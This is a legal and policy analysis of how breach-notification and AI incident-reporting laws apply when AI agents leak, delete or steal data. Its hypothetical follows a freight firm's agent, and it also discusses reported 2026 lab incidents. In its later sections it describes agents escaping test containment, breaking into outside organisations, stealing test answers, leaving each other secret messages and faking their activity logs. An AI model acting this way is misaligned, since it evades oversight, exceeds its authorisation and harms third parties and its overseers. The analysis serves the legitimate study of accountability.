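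A controller can be penalised for reporting a breach late even when its processor was slow to tell it. In 2020 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Twitter's Irish company €450,000 for failing to report a breach on time and document it properly. Its American parent, acting as its processor, had been slow to pass on the information, but the regulator held that the Irish company ought to have been aware of the breach sooner. This reasoning may apply less strictly to companies that aren't in the same group, such as a haulage firm and its software supplier. Even so, a deployer with no working arrangement for hearing about leaks would be taking a risk.

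### Whether a company knows what its agent's logs record

An agent's log can contain a complete record of a leak that nobody at the company has noticed. Two legal ideas might allow a court or regulator to find that the company knew about it anyway.

Imputed knowledge means that what certain people in a company know counts as the company's knowledge. In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), a company had failed to disclose a large shareholding. The Privy Council, hearing an appeal from New Zealand, held that the company knew about the purchase because the investment manager who made it did, even though the board did not. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew about unreported cash withdrawals. Both cases involved reporting duties, which companies could easily evade if only the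 directors' knowledge counted.

But both courts were attributing people's knowledge. If nobody has read a log, there is no human knowledge to attribute, and the AI agent's own knowledge doesn't count because the agent is not a person. Under HIPAA, a healthcare provider is treated as knowing whatever its staff and legal agents know, except for the person who committed the breach. Even if a court read "agent" to include software, the agent that leaked the records would fall within that exception.

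Constructive knowledge is what a company would have known if it had taken reasonable care. HIPAA expressly includes it: the 60-day notification period starts on the first day the provider knew of the breach or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. An entry in an unread log could therefore start the period if a reasonably careful hospital would have checked that log.

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the 72-hour notification period starts when a company becomes aware of a breach, so an unread log entry probably doesn't start it by itself. The company may still have violated Article 32, which requires appropriate security. The European Data Protection Board regards the ability to detect breaches in good time as an essential part of that security, so a regulator that can't prove the company knew about a leak can try to prove that it should have been monitoring for one. The maximum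 fine for violating either article is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An alert makes the company's position much weaker. The Board expects a controller to act on any initial alert and establish whether a breach has occurred. If the GDPR had applied to the Hugging Face break-in, a regulator could have argued that OpenAI's short period for investigation began with the alert of 27 June 2026. An alert sent to an inbox nobody reads should probably count too, since the company chose to receive alerts there. I don't expect a court to treat a routine log entry the same way.

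The Spanish guidance makes it harder for organisations to argue that they had too much to read. It advises those that automate their processing to automate its supervision to at least the same extent. The AEPD also recommends detailed logs of the data an agent processes and the services it uses, and automatic cut-outs that stop an agent if it starts accessing data in bulk. It advises organisations to connect agents to their existing data breach procedures and plan who will limit the damage and inform those affected. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* expects other European regulators to ask for much the same. Under this approach, Hallam could not let an agent make thousands of changes overnight and rely on Dana to skim the log on Fridays.

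Logs help organisations investigate a breach, but they can also contain a great deal of personal data. The AEPD advises organisations to delete data on a strict schedule. If several activities share a component such as a language model, that component should record the origin and type of each request but not its contents. The details should go in a separate log for each activity. This reduces the damage if someone steals the shared logs, but it may also leave the developer unable to tell whose data an agent leaked. The deployer then has to investigate, which it can do only if it has not already deleted its own log.

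Even a careful deployer would miss some leaks. Freshfields describes "shadow leaks", in which an agent gradually reveals sensitive information through exchanges that each look legitimate. A sensible standard of diligence could require Hallam to make simple checks, such as whether an agent has created public links or used a password that nobody gave it, but it would not require Hallam to search its records on the scale that OpenAI did.

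### When an agent leaks its deployer's data

Suppose Hallam's agent posts Hallam's own customer list at a public web address, and Dana notices on Monday at 09:00. Hallam is the controller and is aware of the breach at once, even if it takes until Wednesday to learn whether anybody opened the file. Unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, Hallam must notify the regulator by 09:00 on Thursday. If the list contains bank details or home addresses that could put people in danger, Hallam may also have to write to those people without undue delay. It should take the file down immediately, which limits the harm and may reduce the number of people it has to warn.

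In California, Hallam's duty to notify would depend on what the list contained and whether anyone had acquired it. Names and work telephone numbers alone would not trigger the duty. If the list included social security numbers and Hallam reasonably believed that an unauthorised person had obtained them, it would have until 3 March to notify the people affected. The web server's access records would be important evidence of whether anyone had obtained the list, so Hallam should save them before changing anything.

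Corvid might have to make its own report if Hallam had installed the agent on its computers. If an attacker had tricked the agent into posting the list, the Cyber Resilience Act would require Corvid to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If the agent made a mistake without being attacked, Corvid's duty would depend on whether the mistake counted as a severe incident affecting the product's security. It arguably does, because the agent failed to protect confidential data, but the drafters were probably thinking only of compromised products.

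### When an agent deletes the data

Under the GDPR, a data breach includes deletion as well as leaks, because the controller loses access to the data. The Board treats even a temporary loss as a breach. If Hallam's agent deletes the customer list and Hallam restores it from a backup by lunchtime, Hallam must record the breach but probably does not have to report it. Without a backup, Hallam would have to consider how the loss could affect the people on the list. The Board contrasts a hospital that loses access to critical patient data, where operations may be cancelled, with a media company that cannot send its newsletter for a few hours, which is closer to Hallam's case.

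Under NIS2, if an AI agent wiped an electricity network operator's scheduling system and caused severe disruption, the operator would have to give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, even if the system contained no personal data. A listed company might also have to inform investors, because the SEC's definition of an incident includes threats to the availability of information.

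American state laws generally apply when someone acquires or accesses personal information, so they usually don't require notice when the only copy is destroyed. Australia's scheme covers lost information only if unauthorised access or disclosure is likely to follow. HIPAA's definition of a breach also covers access and disclosure but not destruction. An American clinic whose agent erased every patient's allergy records might therefore have no duty under HIPAA's breach rule to tell the patients, even though the patients would have an urgent reason to know.

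### When an agent enters a stranger's system

In the invented case, Hallam's agent broke into the booking system of Tarn Cold Storage, deleted bookings and put Tarn's customer list online. For the break-in and the deleted bookings, it is largely true that breach law makes Tarn, the victim, report the incident while Hallam, the agent's operator, may keep quiet.

Suppose Hallam reads its agent's logs on Monday at 09:00 and realises what happened. Tarn was the controller of any personal data in its booking system, so the GDPR requires Tarn to report the breach. NIS2 covers incidents that affect an organisation's own services, and the SEC rule covers those that affect a company's own systems and information. The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't require Hallam to report either, because nobody compromised the agent's security and the damage fell on someone who does not use the agent. Under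 these laws, Hallam has no deadline for reporting the break-in or the deletion.

Tarn's 72-hour deadline starts only when Tarn finds out about the breach. If Hallam calls at 09:00 on Monday and sends the logs, Tarn has until 09:00 on Thursday. If Hallam says nothing, Tarn may assume its booking software has failed and not discover the strange login until 15:00 on Wednesday, which would move the deadline to 15:00 on Saturday. If Tarn never discovers the login, it does not have to report it, and its customers do not learn that their details are online.

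A similar gap exists when developers test their own agents. Merken and Scarcella note that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty under American law to disclose it publicly, unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific trigger. They add that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that misrepresented the safety of its AI by concealing known dangers. That power applies to deception and does not give the owner of a damaged system a right to prompt notice.

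The drafters had good reasons to put the duty on the victim. An organisation that holds data knows whose data it is and how to reach them, and a criminal who breaks in will not report the breach. Unlike the criminal, an AI agent's operator is usually an identifiable business, may have a complete log of the intrusion, and has no wish to profit from the stolen data.

The critics' claim is too broad when the agent brings back personal data. Once the agent has copied Tarn's customer list, Hallam may be the controller of that copy. The Spanish guidance gives some support for this, because it treats a deployer whose agent obtains personal information from another organisation's records as a controller receiving data from another controller, leaving aside whether the access was lawful. If so, posting the copy online would be Hallam's own breach, and Hallam would have to report it by 09:00 on Thursday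 unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk. Hallam might also have to warn Tarn's customers.

Bristows observes that regulators and courts tend to treat as the controller whoever is best placed to protect the people concerned. On Monday morning, Hallam is in that position. Hallam could reply that it never decided to collect the list, and a controller is by definition whoever decides why and how to use data. This argument has some force, but if it succeeded, nobody would be the controller of a file that Hallam's software had created and only Hallam knew about.

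California's law may lead to a similar result by a different route. A business that maintains personal information it does not own must tell the owner immediately if an unauthorised person acquires it. The legislature presumably had hosting companies in mind, but the wording could also cover a list that Hallam's agent took from Tarn and stored in Hallam's account, if the list contained the types of data the statute specifies. An operator could therefore owe notice within days if its agent copies a few hundred records, but might owe none if the agent wipes a stranger's entire booking system.

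## Incident reporting laws written for AI

The EU's AI Act and three American state laws base reporting duties on what an AI system did, whereas breach notification law bases them on whose data or system was compromised. A report can therefore be due under the AI laws even when no personal data leaks. These laws would still do little for Tarn Cold Storage, because they require reports only to public authorities or other companies in the supply chain, not to outsiders whose systems an agent has damaged.

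### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The AI Act's reporting duties share one definition. Under Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out in its guide to the subject, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
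- a breach of EU legal obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights"
- "serious harm to property or the environment"

The word "indirectly" suits agents, because the harm often comes several steps after the mistake. There must still be harm, so an agent that breaks into a hospital's server and leaves without changing anything has probably not caused a serious incident. It is less clear whether a deleted database qualifies, because the Act does not settle whether data counts as property. A leaked customer list might qualify because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but only if someone also broke a legal obligation, such as the duty to keep the data secure.

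The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these questions by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents*, published by Tech Policy Press, objects that the draft assumes one system failing once, with a simple chain of cause and effect. The Hugging Face break-in did not fit that assumption, since about 700 agents took part in it, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

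### Providers and deployers of high-risk systems

Most of the Act's incident duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are those that serve as safety parts of regulated products or perform sensitive tasks such as screening job applicants. An agent that removes duplicate bookings is not high-risk. Suppose Hallam Freight also uses a Corvid agent to assign drivers to jobs according to their driving records. The Act lists allocating work by individual behaviour as a high-risk use. The agent gives a night run to a driver who has already worked too many hours, and he is badly hurt in a crash. On Monday 7 February 2028, Hallam and Corvid both learn that the agent ignored his hours.

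Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, Hallam must immediately inform Corvid, the provider, and then the distributor or importer and the national authority. Corvid must make its own report once it establishes that the agent caused the crash, or that there is a "reasonable likelihood" that it did. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a limit of 15 days, which would end on 22 February. If the driver had died, Corvid would have to report as soon as it suspected that the agent was responsible, and within 10 days at most. Corvid can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

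The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. It is unclear whether the provider's 15 days can start when only the deployer knows. The phrase probably refers to cases in which the deployer cannot reach the provider and has to report the incident itself, because otherwise Corvid could miss the deadline without knowing about the incident.

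If Hallam has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also suspend the agent. This is the closest the AI Act comes to a duty to shut an agent down, but it does not apply when an agent destroys only property or business records, however extensive the damage.

Corvid's duty to fix the product comes from Article 20. A provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell distributors and deployers. Article 20 doesn't cover a system that meets every requirement and still hurts someone. Article 73 partly covers that case, because after any serious incident the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the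 system in a way that could hide the cause. A developer that updates its agent every week must therefore contact the authority before installing such a patch. The authority then has seven days to take its own measures, which may include a recall, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

If Corvid built both the agent and the underlying model, it would report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, instead of a national authority. Hallam would still report to the national authority.

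#### What has been postponed

Hallam and Corvid do not have these duties yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 20 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so it probably binds nobody until December 2027.

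Systems already on the market at that point stay outside the rules unless their designs change significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A developer could therefore launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 and not have to report incidents involving it for years. This exemption matters less for agents than for most products, since developers keep replacing the models inside them, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

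### The most powerful general-purpose models

The duty that applies now, in Article 55, covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes their duty to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

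Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days. The deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which mostly follows Article 73 but adds a deadline for cybersecurity breaches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that OpenAI signed the whole code.

| Incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Systemic-risk models (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
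| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

OpenAI had written up the Medicare break-in by 12 August 2026, so the code's five-day deadline would have required a report by 17 August, 24 days before the company emailed Services Australia. But OpenAI would have sent that report to the AI Office in Brussels, which could have passed it on only under a confidentiality agreement with Australia.

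### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law of this kind. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

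Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, Fortune reports. Only these large developers face penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but risks no fine under it. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to meet opponents' concerns.

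New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027 and shorten the deadline to 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or "bodily injury"
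- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, which means "more than 50 people" killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

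Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt. If an agent destroyed a mid-sized company, causing $200 million in losses but no injuries, the incident would not fall under any of the other categories.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. The definition suits that purpose poorly, because a government has little need for a reporting law to learn that 50 people have died.

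### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in

#### Under California law

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The office later told the site that the law was not meant to make AI companies report "every cybersecurity incident".

Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena found each of its elements uncertain. The agents had bypassed their developer's restrictions to steal the answers to a test, which might be deception or just a way of solving the task by any available means. At that time, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

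The evaluation exception was less of an obstacle than some reports suggested. It excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing hacking skills and, as Arnold and Llerena observe, does not seem to have designed the test to produce an attack on a real business. The Californian broadcaster KQED described the exception too broadly when it said the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

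They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to prove, because the harm was small and a long way from mass injury.

The case for a duty to report became stronger after the hearing. In late August, the evaluation group METR published an investigation which, by Mission Local's account, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to describe as anything but deception. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Together with the agents' later attack on another company, these findings do seem to be evidence that a much larger attack has become more likely. Snow's answer was defensible on 10 August, but it would be harder to defend now.

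If the break-in qualified, OpenAI's 15 days ended no later than 5 August, since the company publicly claimed responsibility on 21 July. With the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow, the deadline would have been 24 July at the latest.

Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the test is circular. Before the duty to report applies, a developer has to know whether an incident involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe, but the report is supposed to help find that out. When the duty does apply, the law requires little more than a date and a short summary. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

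#### Under the AI Act

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about Hugging Face. Whether it had to is disputed, and there are three arguments that it did not.

The break-in may not have been a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. Küsters suggests in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in may also be exempt under Article 2(8) of the Act, which covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Article 55 applies once a provider has placed a model on the market, but OpenAI has described the model mainly responsible as an internal research model that it never released.

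Each of these can be answered, though not conclusively. The Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines are not binding, but OpenAI also signed a code that sets a specific deadline for reporting such breaches, so it would struggle to argue that they are trivial. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, not the unreleased model. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, Article 55 could apply to that model's part in the attack.

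The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A lawyer for the Commission might argue, though weakly, that the test became real-world testing when the agents reached the internet. The Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents contained. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a better argument from people familiar with the matter, who say the break-ins could show that the companies failed to assess risk properly during internal research. This argument concerns the weak containment rather than the missing report.

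Based on the text alone, OpenAI probably has the stronger argument about the report. But if OpenAI is right, the AI Act's reporting duty has an awkward gap, because it does not cover a developer's most capable models when they have the fewest safeguards.

#### What the Commission has done

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had entered three outside organisations, handed over documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office found these insufficient and formally requested information on security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

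The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December 2026, although Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and much of the later coverage called this an investigation. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January.

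Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, starting with a request for information. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Office can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

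Even at the first step, a provider can be fined just for giving incomplete or misleading answers, so the AI Office may get a full account of the break-in without proving that OpenAI owed it a report.

OpenAI also filed a report about the German wiki that its agents had taken over. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the planned measures. He would not say when the report had arrived, so nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can judge whether the company reported without undue delay.

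### Why ordinary deployers fall outside

The state laws apply to companies that train very large models. As the compliance company Secure Privacy points out, a business that buys a chatbot or builds a product on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, so it does not have to report anything under SB 53. The EU does give deployers duties, but only for high-risk systems and not before December 2027.

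None of these laws requires Hallam to report what its agent did to Tarn, because removing duplicate bookings is not a high-risk use and Hallam trains no models. If Corvid's model is large enough, Corvid might have to tell the AI Office about a cybersecurity breach. Corvid would first have to find out about the breach, and the AI Act does not require Hallam to tell Corvid.

Even a large developer can be slow to disclose an incident when someone else is running its model. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

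The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, criticised the New York law on these grounds in October. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that thresholds based on computing power cannot account for agents. An agent's danger depends on how autonomous it is, where it is used and which tools it can use, and the cost of training does not reflect any of these factors. Models also become more efficient, so the computing power needed for a dangerous capability can fall below a fixed threshold within a few years.

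Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this worse. Their developers cannot see what happens on other people's computers, so they have nothing to report. Matias and Zhang cite June 2026 work from the University of Toronto showing that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one device to the next, that could change its strategy as it spread. If someone released such a worm, no one with a duty to report it would know about it. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including deployers.

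One advantage of the thresholds is that a company knows its revenue and roughly how much computing it used, while it could argue for months about whether its agent is "autonomous". They also give regulators a short list of companies to watch. The Office of Emergency Services would need many more staff if it also had to handle reports from every haulage firm whose agent deleted the wrong booking.

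A duty could cover more than a dozen developers without covering everyone. For example, it could apply to any business whose agent enters a system without permission, whatever the size of the model. Hallam would then have to report the login at Tarn but not a botched edit to its own calendar. Matias and Zhang also recommend building infrastructure that makes reports easy to file, which would matter far more to Hallam than to OpenAI. They add that there are no agreed standards yet for describing an AI incident, so reports from thousands of deployers might be hard to compare.

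### Control incidents and near misses

Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken out. The White House has started to fill this gap without legislation. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers in October to disclose any incident with their models immediately and to repair the harm quickly. It then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process.

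The day after that appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. According to Hoefer, a "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and this undermines the rules or safeguards that its operator put in place to keep it to its task or under human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

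A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. One event can be both, as the one at Hugging Face was. The 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on a live government website were probably only a control incident, because the model did not hack anything. The agencies do not treat a criminal's takeover of an agent through a hidden instruction as the primary cause of a control incident, because the agent was following someone's instructions.

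A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Before the Medicare break-in, OpenAI's agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, which was at least a near miss. A report on that attempt would very likely have come too late to stop the same agent, but OpenAI might have learned from several such reports that its research agents would try to get past access restrictions.

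These definitions would have applied to the Hugging Face case much earlier than the state laws or the AI Act. The agents' forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before they attacked anyone, would already have counted as a control incident. OpenAI let the test continue, although the practices call for the developer to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen its controls before operations resume.

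The guidance is voluntary and covers training and evaluation, so it does not apply to Hallam's agent. Its definition would also need revision before a legislature could apply it to deployers. A control incident requires a control that the operator put in place, so a careless operator would have fewer incidents to report than a careful one. Hallam gave its agent an inbox full of passwords and no rule against using them. The agent got past Tarn's login page, but that control was Tarn's, so on a strict reading there was no control incident.

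California could still bring some of this into its own law. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that the Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws or guidance documents whose reporting standards are at least as strict as SB 53's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard. Few are likely to choose one that covers near misses when the state's own definition does not clearly cover Hugging Face.

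## Whether companies report, and what reporting costs them

When no law clearly requires a report, or nobody else is likely to find the damage, a company that discovers what its agent did can choose whether to disclose it. A prompt and candid report lets the victim repair its system and helps regulators spot faults that other deployers share. But it also records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which, as Hoefer points out, a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use against the company. American evidence law gives companies some protection when they investigate and make repairs, but very little when they tell a third party what happened.

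### What companies disclose

Companies listed on American stock markets file a form called an 8-K with the SEC when something important happens. Between November 2022 and September 2025, 1,741 companies made 7,856 of these filings that dealt with AI. Nearly all were about business, such as licensing deals and financial results, and safety problems rarely came up. (This finding relies mostly on the topics under which companies filed, not on a full analysis of the text.)

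Companies did not necessarily hide incidents unlawfully. The SEC's rule covers only cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and most damage caused by agents probably does not matter to them. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this kind of filing to AI incidents.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined over 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though the mentions were often generic. A general warning is easy to give and can help a company if investors later sue. But it can also mislead investors if the problem it describes has already occurred. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data on its social network Google+, but its parent company, Alphabet, kept referring investors to general warnings without mentioning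 the flaw. An appeals court let investors' claims proceed in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) anticipates lawsuits over what companies tell investors about AI.

Underreporting extends beyond listed companies. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found that developers and users reported too little.

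Breach notification laws are older, so there is better evidence of their effects. American states adopted these laws at different times. Sasha Romanosky and two colleagues compared the states between 2002 and 2009, and estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect may be modest because people whose social security numbers have leaked can do little except watch their accounts. An organisation that hears about a security hole in its server can close it, so early notice of an agent's break-in may well prevent more harm.

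It is harder to tell whether these laws reduce delay, because researchers can measure the delay only for breaches that come to light. If a strict deadline led slow companies to hide their breaches, the average delay among known breaches would fall. In a 2018 paper, Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne found that share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month an attack was discovered if the company had disclosed it, and by about 3.6% if the company had withheld it. Some of that gap may be a penalty for secrecy, but they also concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks.

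### What legal privilege protects

Legal privilege lets a company refuse to give certain documents to its opponent in a lawsuit. In the United States, it covers confidential communications with a lawyer to get legal advice. A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court confirmed that a company cannot withhold a fact just because it told its lawyer.

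This matters for agents because the most damaging evidence is often the log, which the software produces before anyone calls a lawyer. Hallam Freight could keep its lawyer's opinion about the Tarn incident private, but it would still have to hand over the record of its agent finding Tarn's password and logging in.

Courts sometimes let a company withhold an investigator's report from people who sue it. After a data breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for such work and would have wanted much the same report even without a lawsuit. The retailer Target had run two investigations of its own breach, one for its lawyers and one for ordinary business purposes, and in 2015 a court let it withhold most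 of the documents from the first.

The Capital One reasoning could penalise careful AI companies. NIST's voluntary practices call for a root-cause analysis after a control incident. A developer that follows them every time will struggle to argue that it wrote a particular analysis only because it expected a lawsuit.

In most American federal courts, a company that gives a privileged report to a regulator can no longer withhold it from private plaintiffs. English courts generally let a company show a document to a regulator in confidence without losing privilege against everyone else. Both rules apply only if the document was privileged in the first place. In 2024 the Australian telecoms company Optus failed to keep Deloitte's report on its 2022 data breach from customers who were suing it, because it could not show that the report's dominant purpose was legal advice or litigation.

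Companies may protect themselves in court by writing less down after a breach, but this makes it harder for their own engineers to prevent another one. For a 2023 article, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people about how companies respond to breaches. They found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from putting recommendations in writing, and sometimes from writing a report at all.

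### What Rule 407 protects

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff cannot prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning by pointing to repairs or other precautions that a company took after an injury. The rule covers measures that "would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely to occur". Without it, a company might leave a danger in place to avoid appearing to admit fault.

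Suppose Corvid responds to the Tarn incident with an update that stops its agents from using passwords they find in emails. If Tarn sues Corvid in a federal court, it can't use the update to prove that Corvid was careless or that the earlier version was defective. But the protection has limits:

- Tarn can still demand documents about the update before trial, because the rule only restricts their use as evidence.
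- If Corvid claims that no such safeguard was feasible, Tarn can use the update to contradict it.
- If an agent without the update damages another warehouse after its release, that warehouse can use the update against Corvid, because the measure came before its injury.
- If Tarn sues Hallam instead, most federal appeals courts would allow the update as evidence, because Hallam did not make the repair.
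- California's courts do not apply the state's version of the rule to strict product liability claims.

Corvid's analysis of what went wrong may also be admissible. Several federal appeals courts have held that the rule protects the repair but not the investigation that led to it.

The rule also doesn't protect the notice Tarn needs most. If Hallam emailed Tarn to say that its agent had deleted Tarn's bookings, the email would not count as a remedial measure, because it would not have made the deletion less likely. Tarn could use the email in court because American evidence law generally lets a plaintiff rely on a defendant's own statements.

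Hallam can reduce this risk by sending only facts that Tarn could get from the logs anyway, such as the time of the login, the deleted bookings and the address of the copied customer list. Tarn needs those facts to limit its losses, but it doesn't need Hallam's opinion on whether anyone was negligent.

England has no equivalent of Rule 407, but its judges do not treat a later improvement as proof of earlier carelessness. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology or an offer of redress is not by itself an admission of negligence.

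### The White House warning and the FTC's subpoenas

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department about its model's 20 visa applications. The next day, the White House's Super Intelligence Force called disclosing and remedying such incidents a national security obligation, not a voluntary step (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

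The warning probably created no new legal duty. Aydogan notes that the October statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. A White House task force cannot impose a general reporting duty without a statute, or a rule that an agency has the power to make. Stan reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October without discussing any new laws or rules. The charter's adoption began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI.

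Developers would still be unwise to ignore the warning, because Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

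The FTC can require a company to hand over records of incidents that the company had no duty to report. Its inquiry began in the summer, so it was not a response to Anthropic's October disclosure. But other companies will notice that an official who helps lead the body demanding reports also runs an agency that is collecting evidence against the companies that submit them.

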